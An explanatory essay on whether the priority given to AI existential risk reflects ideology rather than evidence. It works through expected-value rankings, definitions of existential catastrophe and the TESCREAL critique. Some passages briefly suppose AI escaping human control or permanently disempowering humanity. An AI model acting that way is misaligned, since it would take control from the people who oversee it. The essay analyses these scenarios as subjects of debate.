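# Claims that the priority given to AI risk reflects ideology rather than evidence

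## What the charge says and where values can enter a ranking

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or, on broader definitions, the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many researchers, donors and company leaders rank it among the most pressing problems in the world. Some critics of that ranking argue about whether machines will become so capable and whether people will be able to control them. Others say that people put AI catastrophe near the top of the list because of their worldview, not the evidence. These critics usually call this ideology, by which they mean a set of beliefs that people hold because of the group, interest or outlook it serves.

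The charge comes from more than one political direction. In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI had called for slower development, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the US Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Michael works for an administration that wants AI built faster, while AlgorithmWatch, a European digital-rights organisation, wants it regulated more tightly. AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* by Müller and Spielkamp, similarly argues that the speculative assumption that machines with general human-level ability are coming has become a given that constrains every other policy choice.

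Some of the accused make a similar charge against their critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) wrote that industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" were amplifying the attacks on people who warn about AI. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings.

Many versions of the charge name effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and a large source of funding for AI safety work. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, by Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (2026), traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Much of the movement's work still has nothing to do with AI. The philosopher Peter Singer,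 who helped to launch it, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) that its donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. He was answering a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Two other views often come up. Longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter greatly in ethics, and its strong form holds that they matter most. Transhumanism holds that it would be good to use technology to go beyond present human biology. Some critics group all of these views and several more under the acronym TESCREAL, or write of a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. But a person can hold one of the views without the others. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, notes that it is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI and dismiss transhumanism.

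Here, "the concerned" are people who give AI catastrophe a high probability, and "the sceptics" are people who give it a low one. Neither label implies that the people it describes are right. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, is one of the concerned. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who quotes those figures with some incredulity, is a sceptic (Pinker 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*).

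### How a ranking works

Prioritization means ranking problems by how much good a further unit of effort on each would do. For a catastrophe that may or may not happen, the calculation has three factors:

good done by the effort = probability of the harm × how bad it would be × share of the risk that the effort removes

The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, compares problems of all kinds using a similar formula. The charity's *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by one extra person or dollar into scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much solving the problem would improve the world. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that would go away if the resources devoted to it doubled. Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already receives, since one more worker is a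 much larger proportional addition to a field of ten than to a field of ten thousand. When the three are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel. For problems of this kind, the charity measures scale by how much extinction risk a solution would remove, so the probability of a catastrophe is part of scale.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the middle factor, how bad the harm would be, can change a ranking. Suppose a grant to AI safety would remove one millionth of the risk of extinction, however large that risk is, and the same money would save 200 lives if spent on malaria nets. A concerned donor puts the probability of extinction at 10%, and a sceptical donor puts it at 0.1%. Either donor might count only the 8 billion people now alive, or might count the 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) who could live later if humanity survives. For the concerned donor who counts only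 the living, the grant would save an expected 0.1 × 8 billion × 0.000001, or 800 lives. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

| Expected lives saved by the grant | Stakes: 8 billion living people | Stakes: 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 10% | 800 | 1 billion |
| Probability 0.1% | 8 | 10 million |

If donors count only people alive now, their choice depends on the factual disagreement: the concerned donor funds AI safety (800 beats 200) and the sceptic buys nets (200 beats 8). If they count future lives, AI safety ranks first for both by an enormous margin. A sceptic who comes to count future lives therefore reverses her ranking without changing any of her beliefs about AI. Counting future lives raises the stakes by a factor of about a million, while the two donors' probabilities differ by a factor of 100. So the sceptic who counts future lives has far more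 reason to fund AI safety than the concerned donor who does not, even though she forecasts a much lower risk.

The example leaves out some of the nets' benefits. Saving a child from malaria also affects the far future, and anyone who counts future lives on one side ought to count them on the other. Brennan argues that, other things equal, what is good for humanity in the short run tends to be good for it in the long run, and that a better-fed, better-educated population would cope better with later dangers. Nobody knows how large these effects are, but they could narrow the gap considerably.

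The table helps explain why Müller and Spielkamp and Brennan talk past each other. Brennan holds that the real disagreement is factual: if you think AI might drive us extinct in thirty years, you worry about AI, if you don't, you worry about climate change, and the philosophy hardly matters. Müller and Spielkamp hold nearly the reverse. They write that if you multiply even a 1% chance by virtually infinite future generations, no consequence for the present alone can match the result. Brennan is right about anyone who counts only the living, but Müller and Spielkamp are right about anyone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives and is willing to multiply them by a small probability. Brennan answers that few people have rebuilt their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance, since those who worry about AI mostly expect it soon. That seems true, and it shows that most concerned people do not need to count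 future lives to reach their ranking. But some rankings could still depend on those lives, because a 0.1% chance is far larger than one in a billion and is enough to decide a ranking when the stakes are that large.

Real rankings have had gaps about this large. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that, under the charity's baseline assumptions, its 2016 scores made AI risk, the highest-rated area, over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest. Readers could vary those assumptions in a quiz. The framework treats a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life each year. 80,000 Hours says such trade-offs are very sensitive to worldview and value judgements, and that its own figures are judgement calls whose reasoning it does not fully explain.

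Some people reject the table altogether because they object to the multiplication. Müller and Spielkamp hold that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh dignity and basic rights, so no number of future people could justify neglecting a present duty. That too is a value commitment, a view about what is good or worth protecting rather than about what is or will be the case, and it enters the ranking before anyone picks a number.

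### Three senses of ideology

The word "ideology" has a neutral use and a critical one. The philosopher Raymond Geuss separated them in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), in pages that Eagleton (1994) reprinted in the anthology *Ideology*. In the neutral use, an ideology is just the beliefs, attitudes and habits of some group, and every group has one. Effective altruists do, and so do Pentagon officials. In the critical use it is a kind of delusion, and Geuss finds three places where a critic may locate the fault:

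- False content. The beliefs are untrue or lack support in the evidence, or the people who hold them mistake one kind of claim for another, for instance by presenting a value judgement as a statement of fact.
- Social function. The beliefs prop up unjust institutions or practices.
- Tainted origin. People hold the beliefs because of their position in society, or from motives that they could not admit to.

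A belief that serves those in power may still be true. Geuss gives the example of a population that believes its rulers are strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile. The belief helps keep the rulers in power, but it may also be accurate. Critics have long called it a fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how it arose, and Geuss accepts that a disreputable history alone is only a reason to examine the belief more carefully than usual.

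Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, ask how a critic can be sure that her own diagnosis is free of ideology if ideology is as pervasive as critics say. Conceding that everybody is ideological would not help here, because a charge that is true of everyone gives no reason to trust the sceptics' estimates over the concerned camp's, or the other way round. McGrath also calls this everyday sense of the word philosophically untenable.

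### Three claims inside the charge

Critics who say that values drive the priority given to AI risk may mean that values determine how bad people judge the outcomes to be, distort estimates of their probability, or determine who joins the debate. Müller and Spielkamp's position paper contains all three claims, sometimes within a page of each other. Each needs different evidence, and only the second is an accusation that a particular person reasoned badly.

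**Values set the stakes.** On this claim, people rank AI risk highly because they give great weight to future lives. That is often true, and it is not a fault. Anyone who ranks problems has to decide what to count, and a donor who counts only living people has also made a moral choice. Disagreements about that choice belong to ethics. None of Geuss's critical senses applies unless someone disguises the choice as a fact, in which case the fault is false content. Müller and Spielkamp allege that this happens. They argue that a ranking built on extinction looks neutral because nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad, while moral views that are hard to express in arithmetic lose weight unnoticed. The allegation applies less to 80,000 Hours, which states that it takes a longtermist perspective and invites readers with different values to define scale differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom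 offers a different defence in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), arguing that many theories of value make even small reductions in existential risk enormously valuable. If so, the high stakes do not depend on the ethics of one movement, but the argument gives no new fact to someone who holds one of the other theories.

**Values distort the probability.** This is the serious charge, because what a person hopes for or stands to gain is not evidence about what machines will do. A person's values may properly change which column of the table they fall in, but never which row. Someone who longs for a transformed world may find it easy to believe that the transformation is near, as may someone whose company sells AI to believe that the product is safe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. In Geuss's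 terms, the critic points to a belief's tainted origin and invites us to suspect that its content is false.

Values can certainly affect how AI risk is ranked. Müller and Spielkamp observe that probabilities of AI catastrophe come from personal judgements about something without precedent, not from counting repeated trials as with coin flips. Solvability, the third factor in the formula, also leaves room for values, since 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest to score and often comes down to judgement. But the possibility of distortion doesn't show that it has occurred, and an estimate of 0.1% is as much a personal judgement as an estimate of 10%.

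One way to test the claim is to check whether people without the suspected motive believe the same thing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, applies this test to the profit motive. Cynics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to obtain regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. Alexander replies that experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the accusation about money but a much weaker one to the accusation about worldview, because an academic can share a company founder's outlook without having any financial tie to the company.

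**Values affect who joins the debate.** Even if every individual reasons honestly, the group may still be skewed, because the people who found the worry gripping are the ones who stayed to work on it. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at the leading AI companies, and cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which about 70% of members leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. These figures make it reasonable to ask who is missing from the conversation. But they describe one movement, not everyone who is concerned, and they don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong. Ideology here again means tainted origin, but the taint is in the apparent consensus rather than in any one person's belief.

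Critics often move from asking who takes part to asking who benefits, which is a question about social function. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, as Scribner reports. Digital-rights critics usually argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today, and so benefits the companies that cause that harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They found no evidence for one premise, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation, they suggest, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the worry followed. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a critic could make the same charge against this paper. Even if every premise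 held, the argument would only give a reason to talk less about extinction and more about present harms, and would not change the probability of extinction.

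## Values built into the definition of existential risk

Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe requires deciding which events count as one. The malaria net example avoided this problem by using extinction, which is a factual matter to forecast, and treating the stakes as a separate moral choice. But many researchers define existential catastrophe more broadly, using words such as "potential" and "desirable", so the probability also depends on moral judgement. Two people who agree on every forecast can report different risks because they disagree about which futures are bad enough to include.

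In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp centre their criticism of existential risk research on the values built into its definition of existential risk. They wrote as insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and republished the paper as a book chapter under the same title in 2024. They think academic attention to human extinction is overdue, but they object to the outlook on which the founders built the field, which they call the techno-utopian approach.

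### Three pillars

The approach rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better, whoever they are and whenever they live. Together, the three views support the argument that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, much of it in the lives of "posthumans" who live longer and better than we do. On this argument, failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, so we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure, if necessary by exceptional measures.

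Cremer and Kemp call this an ideal type and accept that individual authors depart from it. That is reasonable, but it means that finding the approach in a book doesn't show which of the pillars the book's conclusions depend on.

The ranking of AI risk depends much more on longtermism than on transhumanism. The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives in the malaria example matches a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp take from Jason Matheny, who assumed that humans never leave Earth. Bostrom's estimate for a future of space settlement and simulated minds is 10³⁸ conscious beings per century. But AI safety already beat malaria nets by a huge margin at 10¹⁶, for both the sceptical donor and the concerned one, so including posthumans raises the total without changing the ranking. Posthumans matter far more in deciding what counts as a catastrophe.

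### From posthumanity to "potential"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the original definition: a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four kinds:

- Bangs: intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
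- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses nearly everything we value.

Applying the last three requires some view about posthumanity. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom restated the definition as a threat of premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of "potential for desirable future development". He also rebuilt the four types around "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, never reach it because civilisation collapses for good or technology levels off, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then come to ruin before fulfilling its potential.

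Suppose people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years, without any major advance in technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that the second type puts this future under the same heading as extinction in a nuclear war. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, a billion years contains about 10¹⁷ lives, a negligible share of 10³⁸ per century. Somebody who adds up well-being across all possible lives has to conclude that nearly all of the possible value was lost, but others may well consider this a good future. Cremer and Kemp go a little too far when they suggest that the definition makes the two futures morally equivalent, since two outcomes can both pass a threshold without being equally bad, but many people would be surprised that the definition counts the first as an existential catastrophe at all.

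The plateau was not the main source of Bostrom's own risk estimate, though. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he judged crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. He gave shrieks substantial probability, but conceded that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He gave the example of people now alive, many of whom would like not to die. If "desirable" means desirable for them, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. Bostrom left open whether to read the word that way, and the same forecast counts as a success or a catastrophe depending on the reading.

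Later definitions drop the explicit transhumanism. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Ord's later book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, by a collapse without recovery or by a permanent dystopia. Ord takes this potential to be all the futures open to us. He suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future.

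Cremer and Kemp think a definition that leaves "potential" unspecified is less transparent than Bostrom's, which it replaced. Bostrom states his values, so readers can reject them. When "potential" is left open, researchers can fill it in with their own values, perhaps without noticing. Cremer and Kemp find signs of this in *The Precipice*, whose last chapter dwells on expansion into space. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. In their view, he does not explain why people need farms, cities or states to fulfil their potential, which may not be obvious to someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality.

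Cremer and Kemp also see a problem with the order of events. To know that risk is low enough for the Long Reflection to begin, we must already know which futures are dystopias, and that is part of what the Long Reflection is for. A decent reply, which they anticipate, is that we can start with events such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter, which would close off good futures on almost anybody's view. They accept this for extinction but expect agreement to fall quickly once we consider other outcomes.

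*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) supports part of the critics' case, although Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, wrote one of the main defences of strong longtermism with MacAskill. The paper asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, then no potential is lost under a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Yet this is surely the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" should cover. The definition therefore has to reflect the shift of most of the probability from good futures to bad ones, as expected value does. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 0, the expected value of what remains is 1% of 100, or 1. Calculating this requires a scale of better and worse futures, so the blank in Ord's definition has to contain values of some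 kind, though they needn't be techno-utopian ones.

### One forecast, several figures

Cremer and Kemp also complain that these definitions are too vague for two researchers to apply them and get the same result. It is unclear how drastic the loss must be and how certain we must be that it is permanent. To illustrate, the invented forecast below gives one person's probabilities for where the events of the next century will leave humanity, then adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count under each definition.

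| Outcome | Forecast | Human extinction | Ord | Bostrom (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing intelligent replaces them | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| AI replaces humans and goes on to live flourishing lives | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| A dictatorship rules the world permanently | 3% | – | 3% | 3% |
| People live well for a billion years with roughly today's technology | 6% | – | – | 6% |
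| Any other future | 84% | – | – | – |
| **Risk reported** | | **5%** | **9%** | **15%** |

The forecaster can truthfully report 5%, 9% or 15%, depending on the definition. The second row is included because the broader definitions can exclude some cases of human extinction as well as add other outcomes. Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like intelligent life originating on Earth. On that reading, the end of our species need not be a catastrophe if our successors are intelligent and sentient and live well, though many people would object to being replaced even by such successors.

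Even the 9% is debatable. Cremer and Kemp quote Ord's warning about "desired dystopias", in which an ideology leads people to renounce technological progress completely. If the contented billion years came about that way, Ord might count it as an existential catastrophe too, which would raise his figure to 15%.

Something similar has happened to Ord's real estimate. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with AI contributing about 1 in 10. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report the 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction, and cite a *New Yorker* article from 2020. The headline of Stern's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023) also refers to extinction, although the article's opening paragraph quotes Ord's phrase. Even 80,000 Hours, which Ord has advised, gives his estimate as a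 1 in 6 chance of "being extinguished this century" in its introduction to an interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

The breadth of the definition may not matter much for accuracy. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and a definition that doubles or triples a figure changes it by less than an order of magnitude. When he explained the term for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he mentioned only the death of the entire population and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, which is fairly close to what most readers would assume. But the definition matters for consent, because a voter who hears "extinction" and agrees that a 1 in 6 chance of it is intolerable has endorsed a number that also covers outcomes in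 which everybody survives.

### How rare the values are

Cremer and Kemp add that hardly anyone shares these values. They cite a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. Utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties.

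This evidence is thin. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that no moral theory commands a consensus among philosophers, so a figure like 23.6% would make almost any theory look like a minority view. The transhumanist survey covers only people who joined an association, so it doesn't show how many others would accept the idea, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They cite two studies of public opinion on the value of future people, and both found that support varied with the context or the wording. Their conclusion is probably still right, because few people are likely to hold three uncommon views at once. But they also concede that the rarity of a view has no bearing on whether it is correct.

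Cremer and Kemp don't think a small, unusual group should decide which risks everybody else runs. An effective altruist who responded to their paper online had a fair answer to part of this. A small field naturally attracts the people who care most about its subject, and other outlooks dominate nearly everywhere else. The respondent added that ignoring future people is also undemocratic, since they will live with the results but have no vote. This defense works well enough while the field only produces research, but less well when it gives policy advice. Cremer and Kemp give the example of a 2019 paper in which Bostrom argued that some dangerous inventions might call for real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would include people who reject his idea of a good future.

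### Is extinction a neutral place to start?

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risk from the study of ethics. Some researchers would study how likely global catastrophes and human extinction are, while others would study what would be bad about extinction and what kinds of society are worth protecting. A climate scientist could then help to estimate the risk of extinction without holding any view about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp expect this to make the values in risk analysis easier to see, but not to remove them altogether. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar proposal for the AI debate, where they found that both sides use terms loosely. In one article by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of catastrophe, "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" appear to be synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential risk" primarily for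 extinction.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper, with Michele Loi as lead author, challenges this remedy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a focus on humanity's survival only seems neutral, even if people widely agree that extinction would be bad. People can agree that something is bad without agreeing that it should come first, and treating it as the priority on that basis draws attention away from harms that are immediate and hard to quantify.

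Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also argue that human rights violations should concern even people who care only about survival. Violations can erode democracy, eroded democracies may fail to coordinate, and governments that cannot coordinate may fail to deal with threats to civilisation. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. They admit that establishing this bias would take empirical research. Their judgement that the two paths are about equally plausible is also a subjective probability, of the kind they criticise in AI forecasts.

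Their argument refutes the view that a definition can produce a ranking. Forecasting extinction requires no judgment about values, but how bad extinction would be is open to dispute. Greaves lists several reasons for doubt. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, which makes it unclear what is lost when future people never exist. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and a few think other animals would be better off without us. Bostrom noted in 2002 that even his category of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

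These are minority positions, and most moral outlooks do condemn extinction, as defenders of the field often point out. But this proves less than the defenders need, because people can condemn extinction for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Someone who agrees with her has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but that reason is roughly proportional to the harm to those who live through it, so it doesn't support a calculation that counts 10¹⁶ future lives.

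Many positions lie between those two. One effective altruist who replied to Cremer and Kemp imagined a person with no interest in posthumans, who wants 8 billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years and gives each future person a hundredth of the weight of a living one. He or she argued that such a person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a techno-utopian. The malaria example can test this. A period of 100,000 years is 1,250 lifetimes of 80 years, so 8 billion people per lifetime comes to 10¹³ people, who count as 100 billion after the discount. Adding the 8 billion now living brings the stakes to 108 billion. The grant to AI safety then beats the nets if the probability of extinction is above about 0.2%. The threshold is 2.5% for someone who counts only the living, and one in 50 million for someone who counts 10¹⁶ lives in full.

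So the reply is right about the concerned donor, who puts the risk at 10% and funds AI safety on any of these views. It is wrong about the sceptic at 0.1%, who still buys nets on the moderate view and switches only if she counts future lives on something like the techno-utopian scale. (As before, this leaves out the nets' own effects on the future.)

### What the definitions change for AI

The most techno-utopian element in Bostrom's definition is that it counts a permanent technological plateau as an existential catastrophe. This does little to inflate estimates of AI risk, because stagnation is mostly a risk if powerful AI never arrives. A sceptic who expects AI to stall and technology to level off for good is predicting an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but hardly one caused by AI. If anything, this element counts against caution and gives people a reason to build advanced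 AI, because a permanent ban could leave humanity short of technological maturity. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and Cremer and Kemp blame this outlook for the field's reluctance to recommend stopping AI.

Definitions make more difference when people survive but lose control. Suppose AI systems permanently run every government and company, while people live comfortably but can change nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from irreversible collapse and extinction, and reserves the term "AI extinction risk" for the biological end of our species. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts as existential anything that permanently keeps civilisation from the technological, moral or cultural heights it might have reached. Whether a comfortable life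 without control fits that description is a moral question. A forecaster who gives this outcome a 15% chance and extinction a 5% chance could report an AI risk of 5% or 20%, depending on the definition. A critic who suspects that the larger figure reflects values would be right to ask for the two numbers separately.

But a fourfold difference is small beside the disagreement about AI. One of the effective altruists who answered Cremer and Kemp thought that different expectations about what will happen explain more of the spread in risk estimates than definitions do, and the evidence on AI supports this. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times. Both groups were given the same definition, which,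 as Matthews (2024) described it in Vox, covered only extinction or an extreme and lasting fall in population or economic output. If values explain a gap this large, they must have affected what people expect AI to do.

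## The claim that techno-utopian movements produced the worry

Critics who claim that values shape what people expect AI to do should be able to say which values, and how they came to have that effect. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give the best-known answer in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in First Monday in April 2024. They argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental task a person can, and that these movements descend from eugenics.

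Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes how Torres left the evangelical faith they grew up in, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and wrote about AI alongside some of the movement's most prominent figures before turning against it.

Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why people build AGI. They treat the fear that AGI will kill everyone as the other half of the same outlook, so evidence about who builds AGI and why isn't necessarily evidence about the fear. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These are good sources for finding out who influenced whom, but they can't show how much that influence changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

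### The seven movements and their family tree

Torres regards transhumanism as the core of the bundle. Extropianism, the first organised form of transhumanism, was a libertarian movement that grew up around the Extropy Institute from 1988 and looked forward to intelligence and lifespans expanding without limit. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humans, and want to help this happen. Modern cosmists, whose programme the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in a 2010 manifesto, want people to merge with machines and spread to the stars. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Many of them concluded that AI was the most important subject to think about. The remaining letters of the acronym stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

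The biologist Julian Huxley is the main link to eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. California used forced sterilisation to do this from 1909 to 1979. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Torres called early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" when speaking to the magazine Tribune for *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025).

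Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived too. They point to messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and to a general preoccupation with IQ. They also quote Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system in the movement that subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

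Some of this is ugly, and it is fair to hold it against the people responsible, but it bears much less on the forecast. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, and DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, links to an article on how eugenics shaped that field, but people don't generally distrust regression because of this history. The movements' origins also seem to explain their hopes for technology better than their fears about AI. A wish to improve human beings might lead someone from Galton to Huxley to mind uploading, but it's harder to see how it would lead them to think that a machine will escape our control.

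The overlap of people and money is easier to document. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The founders of the AI company DeepMind approached Thiel after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he invested. Of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding in 2021, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". Yudkowsky therefore helped to start the AI race that he now wants stopped, which fits the thesis well.

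According to Globaia's summary, Gebru and Torres hold that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and their claim is about the people who set the field's goals and pay for the work.

### Utopia, apocalypse and accountability

According to Gebru and Torres, people throughout the bundle tell two stories about AGI, one in which it abolishes illness, suffering and perhaps death, and another in which it destroys us. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes both. He argued that doom is the default outcome if an AGI's goals are not properly aligned with ours, but still thought that people should build an aligned one. Gebru and Torres see both stories as reasons to build AGI, the first because of the benefits it would bring and the second because the work would have to stay in the hands of the right people.

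They argue that talk of safety then helps those people avoid scrutiny. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while, in a phrase Jaiswal quotes from the paper, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". Describing AI in human terms can have a similar effect, because if a system "thinks", people may blame it for its errors and forget the company that sold it. Gebru and Torres contrast this with harms that have already happened, such as those to Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

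In Geuss's terms this is a claim about social function, and those workers have a grievance whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's survival.

The paper ends by arguing that engineers test a product against its intended job, and that a system meant to do everything has no specific job, so nobody can say what would count as passing. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more, but withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead, for example to detect a crop disease or translate a particular language.

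This is probably the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on tracing the worry to techno-utopian movements. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a closely related recommendation by asking what makes a research goal legitimate or worthwhile. The argument is also a warning about risk. Someone who says that companies are building general systems nobody knows how to test already agrees with much of what people who fear those systems say, even if they have different accidents in mind.

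### The worry as a secular religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared AI with apocalyptic faith well before the acronym TESCREAL existed. In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" he noted that early Jews and Christians, alienated from the world, expected God to end history and resurrect them in glorified bodies. He found much the same structure in twentieth-century popular books on robotics and AI, with evolution in place of God and uploaded minds in place of resurrected bodies.

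Torres also likens the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture, and visions of AI catastrophe to the final judgment. The counterpart to resurrection is having your body frozen if you die before technology can make you immortal. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that this is a more influential religion than most of the actual religions in the world today.

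The parallels with religion are real, but the ones Geraci draws are mostly with religious hope. The futurists he describes look forward to the apocalypse because they expect it to lead to paradise. That description fits Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans will merge with machines by 2045, far better than it fits Yudkowsky, who thinks an AGI built with present methods would kill everyone. A prediction can also resemble a religious one for ordinary reasons. Climate scientists warn of fire, flood and a narrowing chance to change our ways, and the way to find out whether they are right is to examine their models.

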